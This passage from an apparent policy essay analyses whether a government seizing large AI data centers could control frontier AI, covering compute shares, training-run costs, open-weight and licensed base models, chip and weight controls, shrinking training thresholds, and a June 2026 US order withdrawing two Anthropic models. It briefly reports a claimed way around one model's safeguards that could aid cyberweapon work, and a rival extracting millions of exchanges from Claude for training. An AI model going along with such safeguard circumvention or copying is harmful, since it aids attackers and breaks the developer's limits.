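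A few giant sites account for much less than that. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 and 2 together had the equivalent of about 554,000 H100s, and Project Rainier's Indiana campus had about 470,000. Using the 16 million figure, a government that took all three would have held roughly 6 percent of the world's working AI compute. It would have taken 87 percent of SpaceXAI's compute and about 40 percent of Anthropic's, but nothing from OpenAI, Google or Meta. How much each developer lost would therefore depend on how it had distributed its chips across sites, which has little to do with how good its models are.

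The training runs that produce released models also use only a small part of what developers spend on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had shares of 22.6 and 12.3 percent. Each disclosed its research spending when it went public, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of its final runs from

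cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where peak speed is in operations per second and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 and a utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, their article gives 5 to 20 percent in one place and 1 to 10 percent in another. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain, because one video model accounts for about 40 percent of its estimated training cost.

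Final training runs accounted for about 7 percent of the $6.8 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2024. That share includes post-training, so pretraining alone took less. But the estimate measures dollars, and final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of FLOP was probably higher. Some experiments also need a dense cluster, and a government that owned the cluster would control those too. The estimate also covers only 2024, before reinforcement-learning runs grew large. Even with generous allowances for these limitations, most of the research that led to OpenAI's models took place outside the runs that a cluster takeover is meant to control.

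### Firms that keep their own base models

Buying a cluster doesn't give a government the models that companies trained there. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could copy their base models elsewhere and continue reinforcement learning on their remaining chips or rented ones.

Denain and Wu's formula gives a rough idea of what this would take. By the earlier estimate, Cursor's share of the training for Composer 2.5 took about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10 percent utilization, that is about 95 million H100-hours, or $190 million at $2 an hour. A developer could do that much training in 90 days with 44,000 H100s, about 2.5 percent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The developer would still need a dense cluster, but a much smaller one than the sites a government would take first.

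The best evidence of how long a developer can continue this way is OpenAI's record with GPT-4o, which supported 18 months of progress, according to Kourabi and Patel. A developer starting today might get less time, because OpenAI began when reinforcement learning was new and the easiest gains were still available. It might also get more, because it would start from a better model and could spend far more on each run. A year and a half seems a reasonable guess for how long it could stay near the frontier. After that, it could keep improving its models in fields such as coding, but would probably fall behind any developer with a newer base model.

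Only companies that already have a strong base model can take this route. They could also pretrain smaller successors on their remaining sites, or split a larger run across several of those sites.

### Firms that start from open weights

A company that has enough chips for a trainer but no base model of its own can download one, as Cursor did. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that the weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

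This route would remain available as long as someone outside the government's control kept publishing good base models. An American takeover of American clusters would not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek, and could even help them, because developers shut out of domestic pretraining would have more reason to build on Chinese models. If publication stopped, companies could still build on the last open model, as a firm could with an old base model of its own. They would start from a weaker model, although Epoch AI describes open models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind the leaders in quality.

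A government could also try to ban foreign models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. A ban might work reasonably well against large cloud companies, which have a lot to lose, but it would be hard to enforce against everyone with a copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A government that had bought data centers would have no more control over those weights than the developers do.

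### A state that licenses its base models

The government could also train base models itself and license them to companies, much as Belfield proposed for his central cluster. The companies would run reinforcement learning and serve customers from their own data centers, so the weights would have to leave the government's sites.

About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research, which left the equivalent of roughly 870,000 H100s for serving customers. If OpenAI had used all of that serving capacity for a model the size of Kimi K2.5, at 16 H100s per copy, it could have run about 54,000 copies.

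A license could limit what companies do with these copies, and courts could punish violations. Taking a model back would be much harder. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because ordinary training already spreads copies and saved checkpoints across many chips. Even a company that had deleted everything would struggle to prove it. A former licensee could therefore keep improving the model in secret, or openly if it moved outside the courts' jurisdiction.

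The government's leverage would come mainly from controlling access to the next base model. Licensees could keep advancing as long as the government supplied new base models. A company that lost its license could keep improving its old one for perhaps a year and a half, like any other company with an aging base model. Losing access would be a considerable threat to a business that depends on having the best model. But the threat would work only if the government's next base model were clearly better than what the company could get from abroad, and if the government were willing to cut off a firm with millions of customers.

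### A state that keeps the weights in its own sites

The government could avoid handing out copies of its models by keeping the weights inside its own data centers. Customers would send requests there and get back only the answers. The government would then need chips beyond those in the pretraining clusters to serve customers and to run rollouts and most experiments, which also use the weights.

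The cost of ownership rises quickly with capacity. The hypothetical 10-gigawatt network described earlier would cost about $24 billion per gigawatt for buildings and computing racks. At that price, Colossus and the Indiana campus, which had around 1.6 gigawatts between them in early 2026, would cost about $38 billion. The estimated 3.3 gigawatts that OpenAI and Anthropic used at the end of 2025 would cost $79 billion. OpenAI expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and 12 gigawatts for that company alone would cost nearly $290 billion. These are replacement costs, and the owners of a scarce resource would probably demand more. The government could rent instead, but that would also be expensive. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

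The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending. That total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it isn't the price of nationalizing AI. Still, it shows how much investment a government would have to replace or take on to own the industry's future capacity as well as its present sites. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3 percent of US GDP.

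The government would also be buying a share of the industry that could grow. OpenAI has roughly quadrupled its compute each year, while the world total has tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and keep outgrowing the total by this margin would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI doubts that growth can continue at this rate without big economic changes. If it did, a government that served the leading models itself would end up running most of the world's AI data centers.

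Google would be particularly hard to divide. About half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Gemini models for companies. The rest supports DeepMind's research and products such as search and advertising. A government that wanted to hold only the Gemini weights would have to separate these operations or replace a large part of them.

This arrangement gives the government the most control of those considered here. Outsiders could advance only by building on older copies or foreign models, or by training on the answers the government's models gave. Customers could collect those answers without ever seeing the weights. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A government could limit such copying by screening customers and watching for suspicious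 use, as companies do, but it couldn't eliminate it while selling access to the public. The government's advantage would last as long as it kept building enough capacity for both research and customers.

By this point the proposal is close to a national AI project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, credit such a project with limiting the spread of dangerous models and making it easier to impose safeguards centrally. But they rate the risks of war, loss of control over AI and lasting authoritarian rule as high, and they leave open how the project would absorb existing private developers. They favor an international halt, so they are not neutral judges. Even so, the question about private developers matters in practice, because the engineers who know how to run these systems work for those developers.

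### What the next base model is worth

The best argument for owning the clusters is that reinforcement learning depends on the base model, so a better base model raises the limit for everything built on it. Companies with old base models might eventually be unable to catch up, however much further training they do.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models grows by a factor of four to five each year, though it has little data on closed models since early 2025. If a government kept up that rate, its models would have roughly 8 to 11 times as much training compute as a company's frozen base model after 18 months, and 64 to 125 times as much after three years. At Ord's exchange rate, the company would need about 20 to 30 times as much inference per answer to compensate after 18 months, and 380 to 990 times as much after three years. Few customers would pay for that much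 inference, and the gains might level off long before that point. The company's own reinforcement learning would make up part of the difference, but the government could do that too. Cursor's decision to pretrain its own model at a giant site also suggests that a new base model is worth having.

The calculation assumes that the government would keep training better models, which owning a cluster doesn't guarantee. If the government fell behind schedule or chose to pause, old base models would fall behind much more slowly, and foreign developers could overtake everyone in the country. Some supporters of public ownership might welcome a pause, but the government would then be using the clusters for something other than deciding who leads.

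### What would stay in private hands

A government would also need to know what to run on its clusters. Developers learn this mainly from experiments. Roughly 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute didn't go to final runs, and experiments accounted for a large part of that share. Those experiments, and the people who understand them, would stay with the companies. The government could hire some of those people or contract with their employers, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, but the companies would be in a strong position to set terms.

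Denain and Wu note that if most of the cost of a model is exploration, a competitor that learns what worked can reproduce the model for a fraction of the original expense. The government might therefore skip much of the exploration by learning from industry, but any company or foreign laboratory that learned what the government had done would benefit in the same way. Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers spend a higher share of their research budgets on final runs. MiniMax fits the pattern and Z.ai doesn't, so the data leave the question open.

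Companies would also keep their users. Coding sessions and support requests can show a developer where its model fails, and Cursor already trains on its users' coding sessions. Revenue from users also pays for more chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the state took over the largest sites, a company with that income could rent many smaller ones, unless the law prohibited it.

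I think the two arguments are about different periods. In the first year or so, companies would have nearly everything they needed, while the government would have expensive buildings and few models of its own. The balance could shift toward the government over two or three years if it trained better base models than anyone else and controlled who received them. To benefit from that shift, it would have to get through the first period, when competitors could build new sites unless other rules prevented them.

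### Controlling chips or weights instead

The alternatives to owning clusters act at different stages, and chip controls act earliest. They affect experiments, rollouts and serving users as well as pretraining, so nobody has to decide which data centers count as training facilities. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, and since November 2026 it has also restricted some remote use of them. Barnett recommends building location tracking into new chips and encouraging small buyers to rent from cloud companies, which would keep the hardware at a few large sites.

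The main weakness is that developers keep learning to do more with fewer chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which built highly competitive models even though export controls limited the compute available to Chinese companies. Just Security similarly argues that controls can buy time but no longer determine who leads. Both judgments seem fair for competition between countries that each have many chips, but they apply less to a small group, which might be unable to get enough chips for any serious run. Smuggling is also a problem, because a government can't count chips that have no sales records, and a small fraction of the world's supply would be enough for a large run.

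Without owning any clusters, a government could require developers to guard their model weights closely. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies may be unable to stop determined foreign governments from stealing weights unless their own government helps. Guarding the weights protects what makes a cluster valuable after training has finished. But a theft can't be undone, and this approach doesn't cover models whose developers publish the weights.

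President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule put some model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025 (Harvard Law Review). Such controls can also affect the developer's own staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. A strict rule could therefore keep foreign researchers from working on the models they help to build, including on safety fixes.

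### Why training thresholds lose force

Licensing would leave the clusters with their owners and require government approval for any training run above a set amount of compute. The requirement would apply wherever the run takes place, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving the run to another building. Its main weakness is that the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

*The Closing Window*, by Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. One of its central arguments is that training thresholds work only if, first, advanced models require large clusters that governments can monitor and, second, the models people can train below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training weakens the first condition. Better algorithms weaken both, because they let developers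 train an equally capable model with less compute, and eventually at a site too small to attract attention.

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a run now needs a large number of chips and a smaller number is available, the time until the run fits on the smaller number is

years = log(chips needed now / chips available) / log(yearly gain)

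The table applies this to a run that now takes 100,000 H100s, assuming that the run lasts equally long in each case.

| Chips available | Time at a 3-fold yearly gain | Time at a 60-fold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 16 H100s | 8 years | 2.1 years |

The last row is the limit above which the institute's draft treaty would require monitoring of a cluster. These times are rough because the range of estimates is very wide, nobody knows whether past rates will continue, and 16 chips might not have enough memory for the model. But even in the slow column, a government that bought every site with 100,000 chips would have to buy sites a tenth as large about two years later to keep the same models out of private hands.

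Better algorithms also help the owner of the largest cluster, so a government that owned it could stay ahead while everyone else reached its earlier results. That may satisfy a government that wants to lead. It would be little help to one that wants to keep a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, from everyone else, because others could still reach that ability later.

Barnett would also restrict some research, including work on more efficient training, because he thinks restraint would otherwise last only a few months. Governments would find it difficult to restrict research, since they would have to keep track of researchers and verify that other countries had no secret programs. He also concedes that heavier use of test-time compute might remain possible only on large, monitored clusters, in which case it would undermine his scheme less than algorithmic progress would.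 Readers can accept the argument about thresholds without sharing his institute's goal of a worldwide halt.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

A government can also wait until a model exists and control who may use it, as the United States did in June 2026 without owning any of the machines that ran the models. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

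Rozenshtein reports both sides' explanations. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

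About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In the meantime, OpenAI had apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats this as confirmation that a supposedly voluntary testing program had become a licensing system, and the Center for American Progress reached the same view.

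The legal basis was uncertain. Commerce had probably relied on export rules that let it impose a license requirement on one company by letter, without public consultation. Rozenshtein finds this plausible for the weights themselves. He is much less sure that using a model over the internet counts as an export when the weights never leave the company's servers. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law might not cover it. He argues that Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Four months after the order, the administration still hadn't published its framework, and outsiders couldn't tell, among other things, which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

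Such orders also have a commercial cost. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers will hesitate to buy American AI if they think Washington can turn it off (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). State-owned serving sites would have the same problem, probably more severely.

The main weakness of controlling release is that it comes after training. The June order, as Anthropic described it, left the weights with the company and didn't bar its American employees from using the models or training them further. A developer that can't sell a model can still use it to write code, generate training data and help build the next one. Controlling release also depends on a company holding the weights and obeying the order, so it wouldn't have worked on a model that anyone could download.
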